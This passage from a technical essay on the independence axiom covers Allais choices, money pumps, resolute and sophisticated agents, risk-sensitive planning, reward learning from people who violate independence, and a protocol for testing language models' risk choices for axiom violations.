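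An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities prefers the gamble both before the draw (0.12 to 0.11) and after it (1.09 to 1).

### How the conflict can cost money

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a money pump with two fees. With the numbers above, it works as follows.

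1. The agent holds a ticket that pays a million if it gets past the draw. A broker offers to exchange it for a ticket to the gamble, for a fee worth 0.02 in utility. The agent accepts, because 0.224 − 0.02 is more than 0.195.
2. The draw takes place. If the agent gets nothing, it has lost the fee.
3. If the agent gets past the draw, the broker offers to exchange the gamble for a sure million, for a fee worth 0.1. The agent accepts again, because 1 − 0.1 is more than 0.87.

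The agent now has 0.12 less than its first ticket would have paid. If the draw had gone against it, it would have won nothing and lost 0.02. Either way, it would have done better to keep the first ticket.

People who make the Ellsberg choices can lose much more. A maxmin chooser with linear utility who considers every possible urn values a 100-dollar bet on red at about 33 dollars, and values a coin toss between bets on black and yellow the same. They will therefore exchange the red bet for the coin toss if offered a one-cent bonus. Once the coin lands, they hold a bet on only black or only yellow, which is worth nothing to them, and they will pay up to 33 dollars to get the red bet back.

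### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that two requirements on choices over time, *dynamic consistency* and *separability*, together imply independence. Dynamic consistency means continuing to follow the plan one preferred at the start. Separability means choosing at each point based only on what can still happen. Hammond called separability "consequentialism", but it is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name.

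Suppose an agent prefers A to B when those are its only options. Now suppose a random draw comes first, so that the agent gets to choose between A and B with probability $p$ and gets C otherwise. If the agent reaches the choice, it takes A, by separability, because C can no longer happen. By dynamic consistency, it must also have preferred, before the draw, the plan of taking A to the plan of taking B. These plans are the lotteries $pA + (1-p)C$ and $pB + (1-p)C$, so the agent prefers the first lottery to the second, as independence requires.

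The last step also assumes *reduction of compound lotteries*, which means that the agent values a plan by its overall odds, however many stages the plan has. Most participants in Halevy's experiment violated this assumption by putting different prices on two-stage bets with the same overall odds. An agent that gives up reduction can keep both of Hammond's requirements and still violate independence, and some planning algorithms do this.

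The first Allais question also has a two-stage version, in which the draw gives the agent a million 89% of the time and otherwise leads to the same second stage as before. Separability requires the agent to make the same choice at the second stage in both versions. But an agent that gives the usual answers plans to take the sure million in the first question and to gamble in the second, so it must abandon its plan in at least one of them.

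Which plan the agent abandons depends on the weights. With the 1992 function, it abandons its plan to gamble in the second question. Suppose instead that $w(p) = p^2$ and that 5 million has a utility of 1.3. This agent also gives the usual Allais answers. In the first question it values the sure million at 1 and the alternative at 0.983, and in the second it values the chance of 5 million at 0.0130 and the chance of 1 million at 0.0121. But at the second stage it values the gamble at 1.07 and the sure million at 1. It therefore gambles in both questions, which follows its plan in the second but abandons its plan to take the sure million in the first.

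### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* distinguishes three ways to act when plans and later preferences conflict. A *naive* agent always follows the plan that looks best at the moment, without considering whether it will carry that plan out, and so gives up dynamic consistency. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do at the last choice and works backwards, making each earlier choice accordingly. It never adopts a plan that it will break, but it may have to reject the plan it likes most. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and gives up separability by carrying it out even when it would choose differently if it started afresh.

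The table shows the value of each agent's outcome in the second Allais question, as assessed before the draw. In the middle column, the agent starts with the ticket for a million and meets the broker. In the last column, someone offers to remove the sure million from the second stage for a fee worth 0.02.

| Agent | Nobody offers a trade | The broker's two exchanges | Offer to remove the sure million |
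|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| Sophisticated | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Resolute | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.224 |

The naive agent pays both of the broker's fees. The sophisticated agent refuses the first exchange because it foresees the second. The resolute agent pays for the first exchange, which it considers an improvement, and refuses the second.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. The sophisticated agent in the last column does this. It pays to have the sure million removed because it knows it would otherwise take it, and so ends up with the gamble minus a fee when it could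 have had the gamble for free. The essay now includes a correction accepting the objection.

A sophisticated agent may also pay to avoid information. If it had to choose before learning the result of the draw, it would choose the gamble, which is worth 0.224. If it can wait, it will take the sure million, and the whole opportunity is worth only 0.195. An expected-utility maximizer never loses by waiting for free information, because it can always act as it would have without the information. Paying to avoid information is a serious defect in an agent that is supposed to learn about its environment.

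Since the 1950s, economists have treated this kind of foresight as a game that a person plays against their own later selves. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) applies the idea to agents that plan for a worst case and later form a new set of possible probabilities. At every point, the present self picks the action with the best worst case, taking what its later selves will do as given. A policy is sophisticated if no self wants to deviate from it. Such a policy always exists in a finite problem with finite rewards and closed, bounded sets of probabilities, and it doesn't need to randomize, but the agent may have been willing to give up some reward beforehand to avoid it.

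### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

Only the resolute agent gets the full 0.224. Whether it is behaving rationally depends on what it should care about once it reaches the second stage.

Mark Machina defended such agents in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. If only what can still happen mattered, the mother would face the same choice as before and would want to toss again, and so on after every toss. Instead, she gives her daughter the treat because her son has already had a fair chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has run stays relevant after it is over. At the second stage of the Allais question, the agent still counts the 89% chance of nothing that it faced, so it still compares 0.224 with 0.195.

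McClennen's defence is more practical. An agent that can rely on itself to carry out its plans does better, by its own initial standards, than one that can't. An agent that adopts a plan because of this advantage has a reason to follow it.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects resolute choice. Thornley summarizes the objection as a dilemma for the resolute agent at the second stage. If the agent still prefers the sure million, gambling goes against its own preference, which looks irrational. If it has changed its preferences to match the plan, it is no longer acting on the preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue for all the axioms of expected utility, and finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and a version of independence for strict preferences, but only something close to one for continuity.

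*On The Independence Axiom* replies that the agent's preferences were about the whole trajectory from the beginning and never changed. This is close to Machina's view, and it answers the dilemma. But it has the awkward consequence that two agents with the same money, options and odds choose differently if only one of them went through the draw. The agent that went through it gambles, and the other takes the sure million. An agent switched on the day before the draw would therefore behave differently from an identical one switched on the day after. Such an agent needs a date from which to count risks, and it is hard to see what would make one date the right one.

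*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), which is mainly about people with cyclic preferences, makes a more moderate objection. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality in action applies to each choice separately and not to the whole sequence. If so, someone with Allais preferences may be resolute, but we can't assume they will be just because they are rational.

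Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends the preferences themselves. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* uses the formula for rank-dependent utility but interprets the weights differently. In prospect theory, the weights describe how people respond to probabilities. Buchak's weighting function $r$ expresses how much someone thinks a chance of doing better should count against the risk of doing worse. Two people can disagree about this even if they agree on how good and how likely every outcome is. Buchak argues that both can be rational, whereas expected utility theory requires $r(p) = p$. This argument makes it harder to dismiss Allais choices as mistakes. But it concerns only what to prefer, and someone with risk-weighted preferences still has to be naive, sophisticated or resolute when the choices come in stages.

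*On The Independence Axiom* uses a gambler who maximizes the long-run growth of their wealth as its example of a resolute agent. A reader objected that sticking to a plan doesn't in itself violate independence, because every expected-utility maximizer does it too. Showing a violation would take a case where the gambler carries out a plan that they would reject if they started afresh. When the gambler repeatedly bets a share of their wealth, maximizing growth is the same as maximizing expected log wealth, which obeys independence. The essay replies that the gambler's utility function becomes linear when gains add up instead of multiplying, so a component shared by two options can change that function and reverse a preference. If so, maximizing growth does violate independence, but not because the gambler sticks to a plan.

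The essay also draws on the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who argues that every case for utility assumes you stop caring about the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. Some decision theorists study *updateless* agents, which choose one policy at the start for everything they might observe. These agents can rank policies in any way, including by expected utility. Choosing a policy at the start therefore removes Hammond's argument for independence but gives no argument against it, so it doesn't support the essay's conclusion that the most stable agents may be ones that violate independence.

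### Why step-by-step planning needs independence

A version of the same conflict arises in planning algorithms. Like a sophisticated agent, dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a run, fixing later actions before choosing earlier ones. This always finds the best policy when the objective is expected return. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies the other objectives for which it does.

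To give the planner every advantage, they let it keep track of the whole distribution of returns instead of a single number for each state. At step $h$, the distribution of the return after action $a$ in state $x$ is

$$\eta_h(x,a) = \varrho_h(x,a) * \sum_{x'} p_h(x,a,x')\,\nu_{h+1}(x').$$

Here $\nu_{h+1}(x')$ is the distribution of the return from the next state $x'$, given the action the planner has already picked there. The sum weights these distributions by the probability of reaching each next state. The immediate reward has distribution $\varrho_h$, and the star means that this reward is added to the return from the next state. The planner then picks the action whose distribution has the highest score $s(\eta)$, where $s$ is the objective.

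This procedure finds the best policy in every environment only if the objective has two properties, each of which comes from one part of the formula.

The sum requires independence because the planner compares the actions in a state as if the agent were certain to reach it, and only then mixes the result with what happens in the other states. This works only if the mixing doesn't reverse the comparison. Marthe and colleagues prove this with an environment that has the same shape as the Allais tree. A single first action leads with probability $\lambda$ to a choice between two distributions, and otherwise to a third. If the objective prefers one of the two distributions by itself but the other when mixed with the third, the planner picks the wrong one.

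The star leads to the *translation property*, which is that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference. The planner compares actions before it accounts for the reward collected on the way to them. In this part of the proof, the agent receives a fixed reward and then chooses. If that reward changes which option is better, the planner again picks the wrong one.

Some familiar objectives fail only one of these conditions. CVaR and the mean minus the variance have the translation property but violate independence. The can-collecting robot's owner had a square-root utility, which lacks only the translation property, so the robot's best action depended on how many cans it already had.

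Very few objectives satisfy both conditions. If the objective changes continuously with the distribution of returns, independence means that it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility $f$, by the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. To see what the translation property adds, take a fair coin flip for 0 or $h$, and let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure amount that is exactly as good. Adding any amount $x$ to both must leave them equally good, so

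$$\tfrac12\,[f(x) + f(x+h)] = f(x + \varphi(h)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives

$$\tfrac14 f''(x) = \varphi''(0)\, f'(x).$$

The ratio $f''/f'$ is therefore the same at every $x$. Apart from its sign, this ratio is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, so risk aversion can't depend on how much the agent already has. If the ratio is zero, $f$ is a straight line and the objective is the mean; otherwise $f$ is an exponential.

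So for continuous objectives, with runs of a fixed length and no discounting, step-by-step planning always finds the best policy only for the mean and for exponential utility. Ordinary algorithms already handle both without tracking any distributions. Tracking them doesn't help with other objectives, because the planner still chooses later actions without considering the rest of the lottery. Quantiles such as the median aren't continuous in the required sense, but they violate independence, so the planner can't reliably optimize them either.

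Researchers do use updates of this kind with other objectives, such as averages that give extra weight to bad returns. Marthe and colleagues point out that these algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy for their objective. In some experiments the algorithms still learn faster or reach a higher average return, perhaps because the altered objective changes how the agent explores.

Route planning leads to the same short list. In *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, Cominetti and Torrico (2013) consider a driver who judges a route by its average travel time plus the standard deviation. One road to a junction takes 11 minutes on average, with a variance of 1, and another takes 10, with a variance of 5. The driver prefers the first road, which scores 12 against 12.24. Suppose the trip then continues along a road that takes 10 minutes on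 average, with a variance of 2, independently of the other two. The scores become 22.73 and 22.65, so the driver now prefers the second road, even though the extra stretch is the same either way.

Cominetti and Torrico prove that, among rank-dependent utilities and two related classes of objectives, only exponential ones (with the mean as a limiting case) avoid such reversals. Under an exponential objective, each independent stretch of road has its own score and a route's score is their sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the best route. With any other objective in these classes, the driver has to compare complete routes.

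### Valuing the whole run and committing to a plan

A designer who wants an objective outside this list can evaluate complete policies and carry out the best one, as a resolute agent does. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this. In the environments it covers, some states are targets with prizes, and the value of a run depends only on the first target the agent reaches. Each policy therefore gives a lottery over prizes, and the algorithm looks for the policy whose lottery has the highest value under cumulative prospect theory.

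In their example, you find a coupon that entitles you to one of two bets. The safe bet gives you a 95% chance of winning 20 euros. The risky bet costs 5 euros and, after subtracting that cost, gives you a 51% chance of gaining 50 euros, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing 5 euros. The risky bet has the higher average gain, 23.3 euros compared with 19, but an agent following prospect theory would choose the safe one. If you find two coupons, an agent maximizing the average gain would take the risky bet twice, whereas an agent applying prospect theory to both bets together would take each bet once.

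The agent does better still if it waits for the first result before choosing the second bet. It takes the safe bet first, then the risky bet if the first one pays, or the safe bet again if it doesn't. With the 1992 estimates, this plan is worth about 23.4, compared with 21.9 for one bet of each kind regardless of the result and 21.8 for two safe bets. After winning 20 euros, the agent can take the risky bet without risking an overall loss, because losing it would still leave the agent 15 euros ahead. An agent that treated the second bet as a new problem would again see a possible loss of 5 euros, so it would choose the safe bet both times, which is the worst of the three plans.

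The best policy may have to pick actions at random. Suppose one button has a 50% chance of a prize with utility 1, and another has a 10% chance of a prize with utility 2.25. With the 1992 weights, each button is worth about 0.42. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 5% chance of the larger prize and a 25% chance of the smaller one, which is worth about 0.48. The coin helps because the weighting function exaggerates small probabilities, so halving the chance of the larger prize reduces its weight by much less than half. An expected-utility maximizer never gains from randomizing, since an average of two values can't exceed both. Like the mother with the treat, the agent also has to accept the result of the toss, because if it evaluated its options afresh each time, it would want to toss again.

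Brihaye and colleagues prove that randomized policies without memory are always sufficient for these problems, and that policies without randomness sometimes aren't. Memory isn't necessary because only the probabilities of the prizes matter, and a randomized policy that depends only on the current state can match those of any policy with memory. The same holds if the agent's objective is average reward over an endless run. It doesn't hold for rewards that add up along the way, unless the state also records the total so far.

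Their algorithm has three steps. First, it removes loops in which the agent could circle forever without reaching a prize. It then works out which combinations of prize probabilities any policy can achieve, which together form a solid with flat faces. Finally, it divides this solid into small cells, computes the prospect-theory value at one point in each, and keeps the best point. The first two steps take time polynomial in the size of the environment. The final search is harder because the value can have several peaks. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of different prizes, so approximating the best value is in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If the number of prizes, the largest utility and the precision are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment.

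The running-time bound assumes that a small change in a probability changes its weight at most in proportion. The 1992 function doesn't satisfy this assumption near 0 and 1, where its slope has no upper limit. Smaller cells should solve the problem, since the function is still continuous there.

A designer can build commitment to such a plan into an artificial agent. With CVaR and stock augmentation, for example, the agent keeps the benchmark the designer chose at the start, so at every later step it still prefers the actions the plan requires. If it computed a new benchmark along the way, it might abandon the plan. Gustafsson could rightly say that this agent has simply acquired new preferences, but that matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because the designer wants the best policy by the original objective and gets it.

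### Applying the risk measure at each step

The other way to plan without independence is to apply the objective again at every step. If $\rho$ is a measure of risk such as CVaR or a rank-dependent value, the planner computes

$$v(s) = \max_a\, \rho\big(r(s,a) + v(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the random next state. Every choice is then the best one by the agent's own current valuation, and the agent never wants to change its plan. This agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability. It avoids Hammond's conclusion by giving up reduction, so the value of a lottery depends on how many stages it has.

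In the two-stage Allais choice, this planner values the second stage at 1, the value of the sure million. It multiplies this by $w(0.11)$ to value the whole opportunity at 0.195. It values a plan to gamble at only 0.195 × 0.87, or 0.17, so it always takes the sure million when the choice comes in two stages. When the same agent is offered a single draw, it values a 10% chance of 5 million at 0.224 and picks it over an 11% chance of 1 million. Its behaviour depends on whether the designer models the draw as a separate time step, which most designers would regard as a technical detail.

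The difference can be very large in long runs. Suppose an agent flips ten fair coins, each of which pays 0 or 10, and cares about the average over the worst half of cases. If it evaluates the whole run at once, it values the flips at 37.7, the average of the worst half of totals. If it evaluates the run one flip at a time, the worst half of each flip is a payment of 0, so it values all ten flips together at 0 and would rather have a sure 1. Applying a moderately cautious rule at each flip therefore makes the agent consider only the case where all ten flips pay 0, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

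Step-by-step valuation can take account of the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies agents whose tastes or attitudes to risk change with what they have experienced, for example because they have grown richer or become used to a certain standard of living. The main requirement is a form of dynamic consistency: if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever state comes next, it must be at least as good now. Haskell shows how to find the smallest record of its history that such an agent needs. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step that they share.

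This kind of memory covers only what has happened, but a resolute agent with Allais preferences also has to know what would have happened if the draw had gone the other way. In the two-stage versions of the Allais questions, an agent at the second stage may have seen exactly the same things in both questions. The resolute agent takes the million in the first question and gambles in the second, because the branch it didn't enter would have paid a million in the first and nothing in the second.

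Discounting makes the two approaches differ even for exponential utility. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the exact objective with a simpler version that Evan Porteus proposed in 1975. If the agent's risk aversion is $\lambda$ at the start, the exact calculation uses $\gamma\lambda$ at the next step, $\gamma^2\lambda$ at the one after, and so on, so the best action in a state may depend on the time. Porteus's version uses the same $\lambda$ at every step, which makes the best policy independent of time but changes the objective.

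Thoppe and colleagues illustrate Porteus's version with an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or take a risky action for a reward of 1. The risky action has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state with a reward of −10 at every step from then on. With a discount of 0.9, being trapped has a total value of −100. The expected value of taking the risk now is 0.917, slightly higher than the 0.826 from staying for one step first. Under Porteus's version with a risk aversion of about 0.11, staying has a value of 0 and the risky action −47.59, so the agent never takes the risk.

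Under the exact objective, the same agent plays safe for about the first 38 steps and takes the risk at every later step. By then, it would lose only about 1.6 in the units of the first step if it were trapped, and an exponential utility is almost linear over such small amounts. If someone restarted the agent at that point with its original risk aversion, it would play safe again.

Thoppe and colleagues prove that Porteus's version never overstates the value that a time-independent policy has under the exact objective. However, the policy it selects may not be the best under the exact objective, even among time-independent policies. When rewards are never negative and every run is sure to end, the best values under the two objectives get closer as the discount approaches 1.

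## Learning rewards from people who violate independence, and testing AI models for violations

Designers often estimate a reward from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. If the choices violate independence, no reward over the original outcomes fits them, but the estimation still produces a reward that compromises between the conflicting choices. That reward can depend on how often the designer asked each question.

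### Fitting one reward to both Allais choices

Suppose that 80% of people take the safe option in the first Allais choice and 20% take it in the second. Many reward models assume that people choose the safe option with probability

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \sigma(kd), \qquad d = 0.11\,u(1M) - 0.10\,u(5M) - 0.01\,u(0),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve and $k$ is larger the more consistently people choose. The difference in expected reward, $d$, is the same in both questions, so the model has a single number, $z = kd$, with which to fit both shares. With $n$ answers to each question, the log-likelihood is

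$$n\,[0.8\ln\sigma(z) + 0.2\ln\sigma(-z)] + n\,[0.2\ln\sigma(z) + 0.8\ln\sigma(-z)] = n\,[\ln\sigma(z) + \ln\sigma(-z)],$$

which is highest at $z = 0$. The fitted model therefore predicts that 50% of people choose the safe option in each question. It does no better than a coin toss, although anyone who knew which question a person faced could predict four answers out of five. Collecting more answers doesn't help.

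With unequal samples, the model predicts the overall share of safe answers for both questions, so the agent's choices depend on how the designer sampled. If three quarters of the answers come from the first question, that share is 65%, and an agent with the learned reward chooses the safe option in both. If three quarters come from the second, the share is 35%, and the agent gambles in both.

### Adding a weighting function

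A model with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function can fit both shares exactly in many ways. The table compares two values of the function's parameter $\gamma$, with $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1M) = 1$. A value of $\gamma$ closer to 1 means less distortion.

| | $\gamma = 0.61$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted utility of 5 million | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Fitted consistency, $k$ | 35 | 153 |
| Predicted safe share, first Allais choice | 80% | 80% |
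| Predicted safe share, second Allais choice | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted share taking a sure million over a 95% chance of 5 million | 50% | 2% |

With $\gamma = 0.8$, people distort probabilities less, gain less from the larger prize and choose far more consistently. The two Allais questions can't separate these descriptions because they provide only two shares and the model has three unknowns, but the question in the last row separates them easily. A designer who wants to estimate utility, weighting and noise therefore has to vary the odds and the prizes widely. Modelling real people would take more parameters, since they differ from one another.

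Milder patterns are even more ambiguous. If the safe share had fallen only from 80% to 60%, an ordinary reward model could have fitted the choices in both questions by assuming about 3.4 times as much noise in the second. Added noise can only move the safe share towards 50%, so it can't explain a fall to 20%. A model of regret could explain that fall without any probability weighting.

The designer also can't work out from the fitted utilities how the agent should act. With $u(5M) = 1.26$, the gamble in the first Allais choice has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.126 = 1.016, slightly more than that of the sure million. An agent that uses these utilities as rewards and maximises their expected value would take the gamble, although 80% of people chose the sure million. To copy their choices, it would have to use the weighting function as well.

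### Learning from simulated users

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward model on a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The simulation runs each action 50 times in each scene, which gives a lottery over results. It describes each result by five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions.

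Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some users followed expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, either with parameters based on the 1992 estimates or with stronger distortions. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the reward and the prospect-theory parameters together.

Each learner did better with the users it was designed for. With prospect-theory users, the expected-utility learner kept choosing worse actions in new scenes even as it saw more comparisons. With expected-utility users, the learner with extra parameters did worse, probably because it needed more data to estimate them.

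This shows that the wrong model of choice can spoil a learned reward, but the test favoured the prospect-theory learner because the users followed the theory that the learner was fitting. Many participants in the Allais experiments do not follow that theory. Tung and colleagues also measured the quality of the chosen actions, and a learner can choose good actions while wrongly attributing the effects of probability weighting to the reward. They regard a study with human users as the next step.

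### What preference training leaves out

Most developers of language models don't face the Allais problem directly because their data contain no lotteries. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) describes the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method, as prompts that each have two finished answers, one preferred and one rejected. Independence restricts choices that involve chance, so no set of these comparisons can violate or confirm it. Some answers, such as medical advice, have uncertain consequences that a rater may think about, but the data include neither the consequences nor their probabilities.

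The training nevertheless involves a risk attitude. Suppose that a model can give a bad, a decent or an excellent answer. Raters prefer the decent answer to the bad one 90% of the time and the excellent answer to the decent one 75% of the time. The usual reward model applies the logistic curve to the difference between two rewards, so the differences are

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10.$$

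If the bad answer's reward is set to 0, the decent answer gets 2.20 and the excellent one 3.30. Training then raises the average reward, ignoring the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It therefore favours a model that gives excellent answers more than two thirds of the time (2.20/3.30) and bad ones otherwise over a model that always gives decent answers.

That threshold comes from how often raters agreed; no rater was asked about it directly. People may agree almost unanimously about a small difference, such as a misspelt word. If 99% had preferred the decent answer to the bad one, the threshold would be 81%. Any increasing function of the learned reward would rank the finished answers the same way, but a curved one would move the threshold. To learn what people want, a designer would have to ask them to choose between the steady model and the erratic one, with the odds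 stated.

### Training losses drawn from prospect theory

Some training methods do borrow from research on human risk-taking. In Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, raters mark single answers as desirable or undesirable. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula. Let $s$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model gives an answer and the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The value of the answer is

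$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(s - z_0)) \ \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - s)) \ \text{ if undesirable},$$

where $z_0$ is a reference point, $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the two kinds of answer count differently.

In KTO's formula, a "gain" is an increase in the model's probability of giving a desirable answer, so the formula doesn't describe how people value risky results. As long as the reference point stays fixed, the average of these values is also an ordinary expected utility, so giving losses more weight than gains changes the shape of the utility curve without violating independence. Prospect theory accounts for Allais choices through probability weighting, which KTO leaves out.

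Liu and colleagues add the assumption that people misjudge the chance that a model will produce a given text just as they misjudge the chance of winning a prize. From this they derive a training method that limits how much a change in the probability of any one token (a word or part of a word) can count and regularly updates the reference model.

On instruction-following tasks, models trained on fresh samples of their own answers beat a strong competitor 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed data set. The new method closed this gap using the fixed data. In mathematics, it let the developer draw new samples up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy. These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence that raters distort probabilities, because nobody in the study chose between lotteries and developers already used similar limits to keep training stable.

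### A protocol for testing a model's own choices

A tester can check a trained model's choices for violations of the axioms without knowing which answers are correct. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that this makes the axioms convenient for evaluation, since they restrict only how a model's answers relate to one another. Andrews also stresses that a model can pass every such test and still have terrible goals.

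The table gives four questions with an adjustable top prize, $x$. The second, third and fourth questions mix each option from the first with an 80% chance of nothing, 31 tokens and 12 tokens, respectively. The last three columns give the value of $x$ at which different choosers switch from option A to option B. The final column uses the 1992 weights with a linear utility.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value | Square-root utility | 1992 weights |
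|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 for certain | 85% chance of $x$, otherwise nothing | 36.5 | 42.9 | 47.4 |
| 20% chance of 31, otherwise nothing | 17% chance of $x$, otherwise nothing | 36.5 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| 31 for certain | 17% chance of $x$, 80% chance of 31, 3% chance of nothing | 36.5 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| 20% chance of 31, 80% chance of 12 | 17% chance of $x$, 80% chance of 12, 3% chance of nothing | 36.5 | 42.9 | 40.5 |

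Risk aversion raises the switching prize by the same amount in every row, while a violation of independence makes it differ between rows. Testing a single value of $x$ could easily miss the difference, because at 60 tokens all three choosers take option B every time. The tester should therefore follow these steps.

1. Choose prizes and odds that don't appear in textbooks. Leave out any instruction to maximize something and any account of what people usually choose.
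2. Give the model one role throughout, and raise $x$ in small steps. Ask each question in a fresh session, in both orders and in many wordings.
3. Repeat each question at a normal sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. With 50 repeats, two shares near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points before the gap clearly exceeds sampling error.
4. Fit one model of the answers with a common switching prize and another with a separate prize for each row, and let the amount of noise differ between rows in both. Count a violation only if the separate prizes also predict the answers to new wordings better.
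5. Run the test again with consequences, for example by letting the model spend its tokens on extra searches in a later task.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show why the prompt shouldn't describe human behaviour. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency, since 12 is more than 11, but the models then favoured payments in Tenits. In another experiment, the models read abstracts of scientific papers on loss aversion. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even though the prompt presented it as a bias. Describing the Allais paradox in the prompt could similarly lead models to copy the choices described.

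Even a clear Allais pattern doesn't show which axiom failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who explained the usual choices without a violation of independence by supposing that people can't fully compare the options. A tester can check whether a model has the same difficulty by slightly improving one option. A model that was indifferent between the options should then always choose the improved one, but a model that can't compare them may not.

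### Which studies test independence

Four studies cover parts of this protocol. Only *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests independence. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mainly measure risk aversion. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the St. Petersburg coin-tossing game.

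| Study | Models | What the models judged | Test of independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Several families, including Qwen3 | Two lotteries, before and after mixing each with a third | Yes, with an instruction to maximize money |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Nine in the main comparison | A sure amount or a gamble at even odds | No |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve | Portfolios with a stated average return and standard deviation | No, though it tests another axiom with a similar name |
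| Huang and colleagues | 28 | The highest price to pay for a game | No |

Tak and colleagues measure independence as the share of cases in which a model's preference stays the same after the mixing. They also test completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that answered at once.

Their test of independence is easy, however. They tell the model to maximize its monetary gain, so it passes if it compares two averages correctly. In their published example, one option pays 30 dollars with a 67% chance and 10 otherwise, and the other pays 20 dollars with a 67% chance and 10 otherwise. Anyone who likes money prefers the first, including someone who weights probabilities and makes the Allais choices. A model fails such a question only by misreading it or miscalculating, so it could pass and still violate independence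 elsewhere.

Without that instruction, Qwen3-4B still chose almost exactly by expected value when it reasoned first. Its fitted probability weights were close to the stated probabilities, and its fitted utility was close to linear. This suggests that it would satisfy independence, but the gambles were too simple to show this because each had only one prize. Suppose an agent weights a probability $p$ as $p^2$ and values an amount $x$ as $x^2$. It values a chance $p$ of winning $x$ at $(px)^2$, so its certainty equivalent for such a gamble is always the expected value, $px$. Yet if the top prize in Allais's questions were 1.5 million instead of 5 million, this agent would violate independence by taking the sure million in the first (1 against 0.993) and the chance at the larger prize in the second (0.0225 against 0.0121).

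Results on probability weighting also vary. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted distortion, risk aversion and consistency as separate parameters in a betting task with coloured boxes. All the language models distorted probabilities more than people did. They treated likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely, which is the opposite of the pattern prospect theory describes.

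Tak and colleagues also offered a choice between an urn with equal numbers of red and other balls and an urn with unknown proportions. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. But red was the winning colour in both, so a model that assigned red a lower probability in the unknown urn would make the same choice. To find an Ellsberg violation, a tester has to ask again with the other colour winning. One version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent to ambiguity, but the team found that it was mostly choosing according to the order of the options.

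### What the measures of risk aversion add

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the most thorough checks of wording and noise. In their basic task, a model chooses between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a fair coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. They asked each question 50 times. They also varied the order of the options and the format of the answer, rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, and added 31 details that shouldn't matter.

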